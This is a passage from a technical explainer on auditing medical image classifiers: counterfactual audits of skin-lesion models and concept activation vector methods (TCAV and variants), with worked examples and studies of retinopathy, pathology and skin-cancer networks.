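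Results were less consistent for the skin around the lesion. More textured skin was associated with benign predictions for Scanoma and ModelDerm, but texture rarely featured in the results for the other classifiers. Brown spots counted towards melanoma for some classifiers and against it for others. Hair was generally associated with benign predictions on dermoscopic images, but could be associated with malignant ones on clinical images. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior researchers, told Stanford HAI that the association between hair and melanoma was incorrect and that an audit gives developers the chance to fix it.

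Brown spots outside the lesion may carry real diagnostic information rather than act as a shortcut. DeGrave cites later evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. Colour balance is much harder to defend as a diagnostic feature, because the pink tint the dermatologists often saw across the whole image probably comes from the lighting or the camera.

Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference on clinical images and always went with malignant predictions. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifiers may be responding to skin tone itself or to lighting, and the counterfactuals cannot distinguish between the two. Either could cause more false alarms for people with dark skin, in the case of lighting because manufacturers often tune cameras for light skin.

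The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which version of an image looked more malignant, but they agreed with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images less often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was negative). They agreed most with Scanoma on both datasets, although other classifiers were more accurate. So agreement with doctors about the counterfactuals is a poor guide to a model's accuracy.

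### Why frequency is not causal weight

Each attribute's count depends partly on how many images could show it, how easily the generator can draw it and how readily a dermatologist notices it, so these counts are not a reliable ranking of what matters most to a classifier.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a ruler adds 3 to the melanoma logit but appears in only 5 per cent of photographs, while slightly darkening the lesion adds 0.3 and is possible in all of them. The generator might darken nearly every lesion and draw very few rulers. Darkening would then top the list, even though a ruler has ten times the effect in a photograph that contains one.

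The team's follow-up test shows a similar mismatch. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount, large enough to see but still plausible, and ran the classifiers again. As expected from the counterfactuals, making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores and raised Scanoma's. The dermatologists had recorded differences in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 per cent of pairs, yet DeepDerm's output changed most, with its average score falling by 0.17. The classifiers may use their scales differently, so 0.17 is not a precise measure of relative importance, but the classifier with the most recorded differences in pinkness need not be the one whose output changes most.

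This test is strong evidence about colour because it changes one property in real photographs without using a generator. The team could not test most of the other attributes this way because no available technique could reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

### StylEx and the search for separate attributes

In DeGrave's audit, one counterfactual may change several attributes at once, so the dermatologists have to separate them by eye. Lang and colleagues, whose work on eye photographs appeared in the first section, use a generator called StylEx to separate them automatically. Its images depend on many internal numbers, each of which tends to control one visible property, such as the width of a blood vessel. StylEx is also trained to preserve the classifier's prediction when it rebuilds an image, which encourages it to represent details the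 classifier uses.

A program then raises and lowers each internal number by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, generates the new image and records how far the prediction moves. It ranks the numbers by the share of images in which the prediction changes by more than 0.15. Unlike DeGrave's counts, this ranking directly measures the effect on the classifier, although it depends on the step size. The program discards any number that moves predictions in opposite directions, to avoid changes that produce unrealistic images, but this could also remove a real feature whose meaning depends on context, such as hair in the skin audit.

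The program finds the attributes but cannot name them. For that, Lang and colleagues assembled a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists, who examined attributes from eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, outer-eye photographs and chest X-rays. Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract, and showed that the method could recover a known answer. Others told the panel something about the data:

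- Thicker eyeliner, the makeup behind some predictions of low haemoglobin, also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Anaemia is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of sex.
- A thicker corneal arcus, a ring around the iris that becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar. Since blood sugar tends to rise with age, this was surprising. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy.
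- The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. (The paper contradicts itself on whether over- or underexposure raised the prediction.) The panel suggested that portable machines, which doctors often use for sicker patients, produce more variable exposures.

Knowing who gets anaemia suggests a likely reason for the eyeliner images, which an engineer might otherwise have dismissed as a quirk. These explanations are hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues present them as such. The panel could not interpret some attributes. Four of the eight classifiers had C statistics below 0.8, the study's approximate standard for a model that has learned something worth explaining.

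### DREAM and the unexplained remainder

Neither audit shows how much of a model's performance the listed attributes account for. This matters particularly for models that can recognise a patient's race or sex from an image, which doctors usually cannot do. *AI alignment in medical imaging* warns that this ability makes bias hard to trace, because a diagnostic model may use signs of race or sex that no human can see.

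Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues published a study called DREAM (Discovering and Explaining AI Mechanisms) in 2025. According to the abstract in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they trained one classifier to predict race from chest X-rays and another to predict sex from dermoscopic images, with C statistics of about 0.96 and 0.78, respectively. They then looked for signals that each classifier might use. For the skin images, they compared groups of similar-looking photographs and inspected 1,000 pairs of male and female counterfactuals. Candidate signals included hair, age, redness, rulers, and stickers that clinicians use to mark lesions.

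To measure how much these signals explain, the team reweights the test images until the signals are equally common in both sexes. Each image gets the weight

1 / P(sex | signals)

which is 1 divided by the probability that a person with those signals has that patient's sex. A simple statistical model estimates the probability.

Suppose hair is visible in 60 of 100 images of men and 20 of 100 images of women. Among the 80 images with visible hair, the probability of a man is 0.75, so each image of a man gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each image of a woman gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. The men and women in this group then each count as 80 images. The 40 men and 80 women without visible hair each count as 120. After weighting, visible hair gives no information about sex, so a classifier that relied on it alone would perform no better than chance.

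The share of performance explained is

(C before − C after) / (C before − 0.5)

where C is the C statistic and 0.5 is guessing. The identified signals explained about 42 per cent of performance for sex in skin images and about 15 per cent for race in chest X-rays. By this formula, balancing the signals would lower the first classifier's C statistic from 0.78 to about 0.66 and the second's from 0.96 to about 0.89. Most of what the X-ray classifier used to recognise race therefore remained unidentified. In an earlier analysis of the skin images, seven signals explained about 44 per cent, and hair alone explained about 37 per cent.

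These shares are not causal either. If hair is more common on some parts of the body, and men and women have lesions in different places, balancing hair partly balances body site too, so hair's share would include some of the effect of body site. The shares also depend on the test images. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images contained one, so the classifier could have learned to use stickers without the measure detecting it. The team labelled only 1,000 images by hand for each visible signal and trained further classifiers to label the rest, so labelling errors may have left some of a signal's influence in place.

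### Testing the audit itself

An auditor can check whether the procedure finds a known shortcut. She could paste a ruler into 90 per cent of the melanoma training images and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, train a classifier, and confirm that adding a ruler to new photographs raises its melanoma score. If the counterfactuals then never show a ruler, the generator probably cannot draw one, and the absence of rulers in the real audit is not evidence that the audited model ignores them.

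She should also train a control classifier on images in which rulers are equally common in both groups. If its malignant counterfactuals also contain rulers, the generator is showing a dependence that the classifier doesn't have. Singla and colleagues' test with smiling men included such a control. The planted shortcut should resemble the suspected one, since a generator that can draw a ruler may still fail to reproduce a subtle change in colour.

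Ordinary validation cannot replace a counterfactual audit. The DREAM team selected training images so that melanoma was more common in one sex, and reversed the pattern in test images from other hospitals. As the association grew stronger, performance stayed high or improved on held-out images from the training hospitals but fell on images from the other hospitals. It fell by only 6 per cent when the odds ratio, a measure of the association between sex and melanoma, changed from 0.5 to 2, but much more for extreme reversals. In the original data, this ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185 between sources.

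Comparing counterfactuals from two generators can expose artifacts introduced by one of them. DeGrave and colleagues retrained a generator of the same design and found that the same attributes varied, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But two generators of the same design may share a weakness. A better comparison would use a different kind of generator, such as a diffusion model, or the patch-based search of Kelly and colleagues, which needs no generator.

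A feature that only one of two generators shows is still worth testing directly, because the other may be unable to produce it. Lang and colleagues warn that StyleGAN, the type of generator behind StylEx, can work poorly on clinical skin photographs because their backgrounds, angles and lighting vary. DREAM used a generator of this type on dermoscopic images, which are more uniform, but about 60 per cent of its starting points still failed to produce a usable pair.

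An auditor can test a suspected feature directly by editing it in real images, as DeGrave's team did with colour. Sometimes the edit can be made on the patient. DeGrave describes researchers who photographed skin lesions before and after marking the surrounding skin with gentian violet, a surgical dye. They found that a skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe relied partly on the marks. Direct editing works for features that no generator can draw, but somebody has to suspect the feature first. A digital edit can also leave traces, so the auditor should make a similar edit elsewhere in the image, or in a neutral colour, and check that it doesn't change the model's output.

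### Retraining, and auditing again

If the edit confirms a shortcut, the developer can retrain the model and repeat the audit. To remove hair as a shortcut, the DREAM team selected training images so that hair was equally common in men and women, trained a new classifier to predict sex, and compared groups of similar photographs again. This time, stickers emerged as a likely signal. Removing the most obvious shortcut can therefore reveal another or make the model rely on it more.

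Balancing the data in this way means discarding images. A counterfactual generator can instead add hair to some training photographs and remove it from others. The developer trains the model on both versions of each photograph, labelled with the same diagnosis, so that hair no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. The developer can also penalise the model whenever its outputs for the two versions differ.

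The counterfactuals from the audit are unsuitable for retraining because the generator can change anything that shifts the classifier's prediction, including the lesion itself. If a developer kept the label "melanoma" on an image whose lesion had been made pale and even, the model would learn to ignore real signs of cancer. The images for retraining must change the shortcut and preserve the signs of disease, and a dermatologist should check a sample of them. The developer should also edit melanomas and harmless lesions equally often. Otherwise, the faint traces that a generator leaves in its images could become a new shortcut.

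The retrained model needs a new generator, because the old one learned which image changes alter the old model's output. It also needs a test on unaltered photographs from hospitals where the shortcut is distributed differently, because a model that gives the same score with and without computer-drawn hair may still respond to real hair.

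## Computing a concept activation vector and a TCAV score

With a concept activation vector (CAV), a clinician names the feature first, and the calculation needs no image generator. This differs from a counterfactual audit, where someone has to work out from the generated images which feature changed.

### The procedure

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether haemorrhages push a retinopathy network towards the grade "moderate". The procedure that Kim and colleagues introduced has seven steps:

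1. Collect photographs that show haemorrhages (the concept examples) and others to compare them with (the non-concept examples), usually chosen at random.
2. Choose a layer of the network.
3. Run all these photographs through the network and record the layer's activations as one long list per photograph. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, for example, gives a list of 100,352 numbers.
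4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations alone. The boundary between its two answers is flat: a line if there are two activations, a plane if there are three, and a "hyperplane" if there are more.
5. Take the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This vector is the CAV, written v.
6. For each photograph labelled "moderate", compute the conceptual sensitivity S = ∇h · v.
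7. Divide the number of these photographs with S above zero by the total number. The result is the TCAV score.

In step 6, h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, which turns activations into the logit for "moderate". Its gradient, ∇h, gives the rate at which that logit rises with each activation. The dot product multiplies each entry of ∇h by the matching entry of v and adds the results. S is therefore the rate at which the logit would rise if the photograph's activations moved in the direction of the CAV.

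The photographs in step 1 define the concept "haemorrhage" for the method and can come from another hospital or dataset. Step 6 uses the photographs whose grades the analyst wants to explain, and these need no haemorrhage labels.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The concept examples average (3, 1) and the non-concept examples average (1, 1). Subtracting one mean from the other gives (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. (This is a shortcut for training a classifier. The two methods give the same direction if both sets scatter equally in every direction around their means.)

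The class contains four photographs. Since v is (1, 0), each sensitivity is simply the first entry of the gradient:

| Photograph | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | Yes |
| C | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.3 | No |
| D | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | Yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A small step towards the concept would raise the logit for three quarters of the photographs. The score does not measure how many of the photographs show haemorrhages, or how much of the prediction haemorrhages account for.

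The score also depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If photograph C had a sensitivity of −3 instead of −0.3, the average sensitivity would fall from 0.125 to −0.55, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. Photographs A and B count equally, although A's sensitivity is five times B's. B's logit depends mostly on the second activation, which this CAV leaves out.

A positive sensitivity does not guarantee that the grade becomes more likely. If a step towards haemorrhages raises the logit for "moderate" by 0.2 and the logit for "severe" by 0.5, "moderate" becomes less likely relative to "severe". An analyst should therefore compute the scores for neighbouring grades too.

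### Repeated training and the test against 0.5

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random sets. The CAV also changes with the random choice of non-concept examples. If another random selection in the example above had a mean of (1, 1.3) instead of (1, 1), the CAV would tilt by about 8.5 degrees, the sensitivity of photograph B would drop just below zero, and the TCAV score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

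Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time. Each run gives its own TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of these scores with 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no consistent effect on the logit:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

Suppose ten runs give a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Then t is 0.20 / 0.032, or about 6.3. With ten runs, a t above 2.26 or below −2.26 is significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the analyst would keep this concept. A concept whose scores cluster around 0.1 would also pass the test, because it consistently pushes the network away from the class.

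Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. Kim and colleagues use an m of 2, which would lower a level of 0.05 to 0.025. An analyst who tries eight findings in each of five layers runs 40 tests. At a level of 0.05, she would expect about two false alarms if none of the findings mattered. Her corrected level should be 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125.

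In a network for everyday photographs, this procedure removed a misleading result. The concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important. (The t-test has weaknesses of its own. For one thing, with enough runs even a trivial departure from 0.5 becomes significant.)

### When sensitivities are close to zero

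More data makes the CAV itself more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using four times as many examples roughly halves the typical error. They confirm this on images, text, tables and a mixture of data types.

The TCAV score may not settle in the same way. If many sensitivities are close to zero, tiny changes in the CAV can flip their signs, so the score can keep varying however large N becomes. Averaging the scores over several runs makes the variance roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs. The official software divides the available random images into separate batches and trains one CAV on each, so more runs mean fewer images per run.

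Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the images in this way. They train one CAV on all of them and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one. A photograph with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half.

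With α set to 5, the four photographs in the example contribute 0.99, 0.69, 0.07 and 0.84, for a smooth score of 0.65. The 8.5-degree tilt lowers this score by 0.08, to 0.57, and lowers the ordinary score by 0.25.

The result depends on α, and a very large value gives the ordinary count. Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for α, both assuming that the sensitivities are normally distributed. The first matches the average that repeated runs would give, with no more variance. The second makes each photograph's contribution the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. The smooth score is a sensible addition for borderline concepts, but a report should also give the ordinary score so that readers can compare it with published results.

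### Captions as a known answer

A TCAV score is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what a network uses. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case in which they approximately knew the answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object. In the others, each caption had a fixed probability, which differed between versions, of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". They trained one network on each of the four versions, and each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both.

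To find out whether the networks used the picture or the caption, they tested them on photographs without captions. If a network remained accurate, it must have learned to use the picture. They then computed one CAV for the picture and another for the caption. For the caption CAV, they used examples that kept the caption intact but had all other pixels shuffled.

The TCAV scores closely followed the results of the accuracy test. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, the networks' accuracy without captions rose as the captions they had trained on became less reliable, and the score for the picture also rose.

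This is good evidence that TCAV can separate sources of information as different as a caption and a cucumber. It is weaker evidence that TCAV can separate small haemorrhages from microaneurysms, which look much alike and often occur in the same eye. The known answer is also only approximate, because a network that has always seen captions might do badly on a photograph without one simply because it is unfamiliar.

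Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same answer from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used two of the four networks and two types of map. Each person saw six sets of four photographs with their maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map led them to the correct answer, the other did not.

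These maps failed to convey a simple fact about the networks. The experiment provides less evidence about TCAV, because the participants never had to interpret a TCAV score. A score of 0.75 is easy to misread, for example as the share of photographs that show the finding.

### Choosing the layer

The accuracy of the linear classifier gives a first indication of where the network represents a concept. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers recognised colours well in every layer, but recognised objects and people more accurately in later layers. An analyst might therefore look for redness in an early layer and for laser scars in a late one. High accuracy shows that a layer encodes the concept, but not that later layers use it, so the next step is to compute sensitivities.

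The accuracy must come from images that the classifier has not seen, because in a layer with 100,000 activations a linear classifier can almost always separate 60 training images perfectly, even if their labels are random. Kim and colleagues hold out a test set one third the size of the training set, which would be only 20 images here. If the classifier gets 14 of them right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 46 to 88 per cent, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

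Later layers affect the prediction more directly, but the last layer before the logits is a poor choice. Each logit is usually a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every photograph. All the sensitivities then have the same sign, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent scores for the same concept. Selecting the layer with the most striking score would therefore be misleading. It is better to choose several layers in advance and report all their scores.

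### Collecting the examples

For one class of everyday photographs, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images of each concept, which they found with a search engine, but that number is not a general rule. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *LG-CAV* that CAVs trained on few images were of low quality. Subtle clinical findings probably need more examples than obvious ones.

The examples should differ from the comparison images in the concept and as little else as possible. If every photograph with a haemorrhage came from one camera, the CAV would partly represent the camera. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a CAV can represent a concept at a particular place in the image, so the examples should include haemorrhages in different parts of the retina.

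One quick check on a CAV is to sort other images by how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits. A clinician could likewise check what else the highest-ranked retinal photographs have in common.

In medicine, findings tend to occur together, and photographs that show only one may be rare. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, therefore make their own examples by cutting expert-outlined lesions out of retinal photographs and pasting them onto healthy ones. For each comparison image, they paste healthy tissue in the same way, so both sets contain traces of pasting and differ mainly in the lesion. Pasting more lesions makes the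 concept stronger but the image less natural. The method needs outlined lesions, but only for a small number of photographs.

### Difference of means

The classifier in step 4 learns to separate two sets of images, and the vector it finds can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the two activations tend to rise and fall together in both sets, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, because both respond to the brightness of the photograph. The best classifier then subtracts part of the second activation to cancel the effect of brightness. Its vector points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from (1, 0). With this vector, photograph B has a negative sensitivity, and the TCAV score is 0.5 instead of 0.75.

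In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend subtracting the mean activations of the non-concept examples from those of the concept examples, as in the original calculation, and call the result a pattern-CAV. To test it, they added artificial concepts to real images, such as a printed time on photographs of skin lesions and extra brightness on X-rays of children's hands, and measured how each image's activations changed. Pattern-CAVs matched this change better than classifier CAVs did in all 13 convolutional layers of one network. Pattern-CAVs were likely to do well on this test because they are computed from a similar difference between activations with and without the concept. But the test is still the right one for a method that measures the effect of adding a concept.

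A further test used computer-drawn birds whose species was determined by a single part, such as the beak or the wing. A network had to use that part to identify the species, so the part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs gave scores of 0 or 1 for all three networks, while classifier CAVs did so for only one.

Difference of means is also faster than training a classifier, by a factor of 46 on average in a measurement cited by Wenkmann and Garreau. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that some of the alternatives are nearly the same method. FastCAV, which subtracts the mean of all the images from the mean of the concept examples, gives exactly half the pattern-CAV when there are equal numbers of concept and non-concept examples. Halving the vector does not change the signs of the directional derivatives, so the TCAV scores are identical.

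Difference of means is the better default for TCAV. Pahde and colleagues still prefer a classifier for deciding whether an image contains the concept, because it is best at separating images.

### Relative vectors for similar findings

Similar findings often have similar CAVs, and their scores may not show which matters more. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, photographs with haemorrhages have a mean of (3, 1) and photographs with microaneurysms have a mean of (3, 2). With the same non-concept mean of (1, 1), the two CAVs are only 27 degrees apart, and both findings have a TCAV score of 0.75.

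A relative CAV uses one finding as the comparison for the other. The direction from microaneurysms to haemorrhages is (0, −1). The four sensitivities are 0.2, −0.9, −0.4 and −0.1, so the score is 0.25. Replacing microaneurysms with haemorrhages would therefore lower the logit for three of the four photographs, which the separate scores did not show.

When there are more than two findings, Kim and colleagues compare each one with all the others combined. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the one on diabetic retinopathy. A relative score does not show whether either finding matters in absolute terms. A score of 0.25 could also arise if both findings lowered the logit and haemorrhages lowered it more.

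### Regression vectors for measured quantities

Some findings are a matter of degree. Pathologists, for example, grade breast cancer partly by how large and irregular the cell nuclei are, and dividing tissue into "large nuclei" and "not large nuclei" would require an arbitrary cut-off. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, avoid this by fitting a linear regression that predicts a measurement, such as the average area of the nuclei, from a layer's activations. The regression's weights form a vector that points towards larger nuclei and replaces the CAV.

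They also propose a score that takes size into account:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. If R² is close to zero, the vector is little better than a random direction, and Br is small whatever the sensitivities are. The sensitivities of the four photographs in the example have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so an R² of 0.5 would give a Br of about 0.22. Graziani and colleagues then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the strongest concept in an analysis always has a Br of 1 or −1. These scaled scores can rank the concepts within one analysis but can't be compared between networks.

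They tested the method on a network that detects tumour tissue in lymph nodes, using measurements from 300 patches of breast tissue. For the contrast of the texture inside the nuclei, TCAV was 0.75 and Br was 0.25. For a texture measure called correlation, TCAV was 0.1 and Br was −1, so correlation counted four times as strongly, and against a tumour. TCAV alone would have shown the opposite directions but not the difference in strength.

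The formula also helped with the Euler coefficient, which describes the shape of the nuclei and which the network did not seem to represent. Over 30 repetitions, the coefficient's TCAV scores differed from 0.5 with a p-value of 0.01, at the threshold for significance. Its Br scores were close to zero, with a p-value of 1.0.

### Regions instead of directions

A CAV assumes that a concept lies in one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network need not arrange concepts this way. A network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras might place the two striped animals at opposite corners of a square and the two plain ones at the other corners, so that no straight line separates striped from plain. Retinal haemorrhages can look like dots, blots or flames, so their activations might also form several clusters.

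"Concept Activation Regions" (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the linear classifier with one that can draw a curved boundary, and calls the area on the concept's side a concept activation region. In the paper's tests, with 200 examples that contained the concept and 200 that didn't, this classifier recognised concepts in new data more accurately than linear classifiers, especially in late layers. A curved boundary has no single perpendicular direction, so the paper also replaces the TCAV score with a TCAR score, which is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

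Crabbé and van der Schaar judged both scores by how well they correlated with the true share of each class that shows the concept. The correlation was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV on heartbeats in electrocardiograms, and 0.86 and 0.52 on photographs of birds. This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV was not meant to measure how common a concept is. The comparison was also made in the penultimate layer, where TCAV can usually only be 0 or 1 for a model with two possible answers, like the one for heartbeats, and so can hardly track a proportion.

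The more important difference is that TCAR does not use the gradient. Suppose half of the melanoma photographs in a dataset contain a sticker, and the chosen layer encodes its presence. The TCAR score for stickers would be about 0.5 even if the rest of the network did not use that information. TCAR therefore shows what a layer represents, but an analyst still needs a sensitivity to determine whether the prediction depends on it.

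In their medical example, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. The network's inputs included two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tissue looks, but not the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors derive from them. Classifiers could recognise each grade from the network's activations with an accuracy of 90 to 100 per cent, and higher grades went with higher predicted mortality. These results agree with medical knowledge but are not very surprising, since the grade follows directly from the two scores. The classifiers had flat boundaries, so the example does not show that curved ones are necessary.

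### Labels from a vision-language model

Collecting examples is the most laborious part of the procedure, and several recent methods use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to do it. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the main ways of getting labels from such a model: measuring how well an image matches a written description of the concept, having a model draw a box around the concept, or asking the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows a haemorrhage.

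Huang and colleagues use the first approach and need no labelled examples of the concept. A vision-language model scores a shared pool of images by how well each matches the description. The program then adjusts a vector in the activations of the network under study until the images' similarity to that vector reproduces the scores. The two networks produce scores with different averages and spreads, so the program puts them on the same scale before comparing them. Without that correction, the method did not reliably improve on ordinary CAVs.

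*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of concepts. It lists visual attributes for each class, and a second model outlines them in the images. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. It then computes each CAV as a difference of means, using only the outlined regions to exclude the background.

These methods did well on everyday photographs and on images of birds and dogs. Corbetta and colleagues point out that medical findings are harder because they are subtle and specific to the field. If a vision-language model mistakes dust on the lens for microaneurysms, the CAV will partly represent dust, and the t-test will not reveal the error because it recurs in every run. An ophthalmologist should therefore check a sample of the labels, including some for images the model rejected.

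## What concept vectors have shown about medical models

### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on the retinopathy network described in the first section and discussed the scores with a doctor who knows the disease. For proliferative retinopathy, the highest grade, the findings that doctors associate with that grade scored high, and a finding with no diagnostic value scored low.

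For mild retinopathy, microaneurysms had a high score, as expected. HMA, which the paper describes as aneurysms, also had a high score, although it is more typical of moderate disease. The network also tended to grade mild cases as moderate, which Kim and colleagues regard as consistent with HMA's high score. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight in mild cases.

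The TCAV scores therefore matched medical knowledge for the top grade but not for the mild grade. The mismatch fits the network's over-grading of mild eyes, but it doesn't establish that HMA caused those errors. A step towards HMA raises the logit for "mild", which on its own would make the network call more eyes mild. HMA could explain the over-grading only if it raised the logit for "moderate" by more, which the mild-grade scores don't measure. The sensitive thresholds that Krause and colleagues described could also produce grades that are too high. Kim and colleagues did not test the explanation by adding HMA to photographs or removing it.

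In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) trained a grading network on more than 33,800 photographs from four public datasets. They tested six findings: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates (fatty deposits), soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches), abnormal small vessels within the retina (IRMA), and newly grown vessels. For each finding, they used 45 photographs that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 that did not, balancing the other findings between the two groups. They then computed scores for 50 photographs of each grade.

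Most of the results followed the grading guidelines. Microaneurysms ranked highest for mild disease and new vessels for proliferative disease. But IRMA, which doctors associate mainly with severe disease, ranked highest for moderate disease. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several photographs labelled moderate contained IRMA. The network had also graded several severe cases as moderate.

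In both papers, the networks respond to the expected findings at the extremes of the scale. Both papers also describe a network that confused two adjacent grades, and in which a sign of the higher grade scored high for the lower one. However, Kim's network graded too high, while Storås's graded too low. Storås's error fits its score better, because if IRMA raises the logit for "moderate", the network may well grade a severe case with IRMA as moderate. Storås and Sundgaard did not edit any photographs either, and their scores come from a single layer.

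They also compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts the six findings and then computes the grade from them alone. They could train it only on the one dataset with labels for all six findings, which had 1,842 photographs. On test photographs from all four datasets, it graded 24.8 per cent correctly, compared with 81.2 per cent for the ordinary network. The gap was smaller on test photographs from the dataset it was trained on, where it graded 55.0 per cent correctly and the ordinary network 66.7 per cent.

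A clinician can correct a finding that the bottleneck model got wrong and see the grade change. Correcting all such findings raised the model's balanced accuracy from 56.0 to 59.0 per cent. Balanced accuracy reached 69.4 per cent when Storås and Sundgaard corrected findings only in the photographs that the model had graded wrongly, but a clinic would not know which photographs those were. Storås and Sundgaard conclude that TCAV offers the better trade-off until larger datasets have labels for the findings.

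### Early studies of tissue, skin and the heart

In the tumour-tissue network that Graziani and colleagues studied in 2018, higher contrast inside the cell nuclei pushed the prediction towards a tumour. This confirmed what pathologists expected, since their grading system for breast cancer treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. A simpler method, correlating measurements of the tissue patches with the network's output, gave a similar result. Contrast had the strongest correlation, at 0.41. This check is not fully independent, because contrast may simply occur alongside something else that the network uses.

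Later work on tissue slides has moved to concepts that pathologists name in their reports. Innani and colleagues list dead tissue, sieve-like glands, dividing cells and immune cells among them, and note that such explanations require labelling. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) aims to avoid this. For each slide, its model shows the 20 patches that received the most attention, the concepts present in each patch, and how much each concept contributed to the prediction for the whole slide.

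*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) tested a network from a successful entry in a 2017 competition. The network distinguishes melanomas from ordinary moles and from seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths. The concepts were patterns that dermatologists look for through a dermatoscope, such as the mesh of pigmented lines in a mole. They came from two public datasets with expert labels, and the researchers trained 20 concept vectors for each concept.

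On the larger dataset (823 images), the scores matched the textbooks almost exactly. Regular line networks, streaks and dots raised the logit for a mole, while irregular ones and a blue-white veil over the lesion raised the logit for melanoma. On the smaller dataset (200 images), many of the linear classifiers were hardly better than chance at recognising their concept, so Lucieri and colleagues left out those below 55 per cent accuracy.

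The study mostly confirmed expectations. As a further check, Lucieri and colleagues ranked other images along each vector and found that the top images showed the expected patterns. This is evidence that the vectors represent those patterns, but it does not show that the network relies on them. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, so a vector trained on them may partly represent melanoma in general. Such a vector would raise the melanoma logit whether or not the network uses streaks. ExAID, a later framework described in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022), adds a map of where each concept appears in the image.

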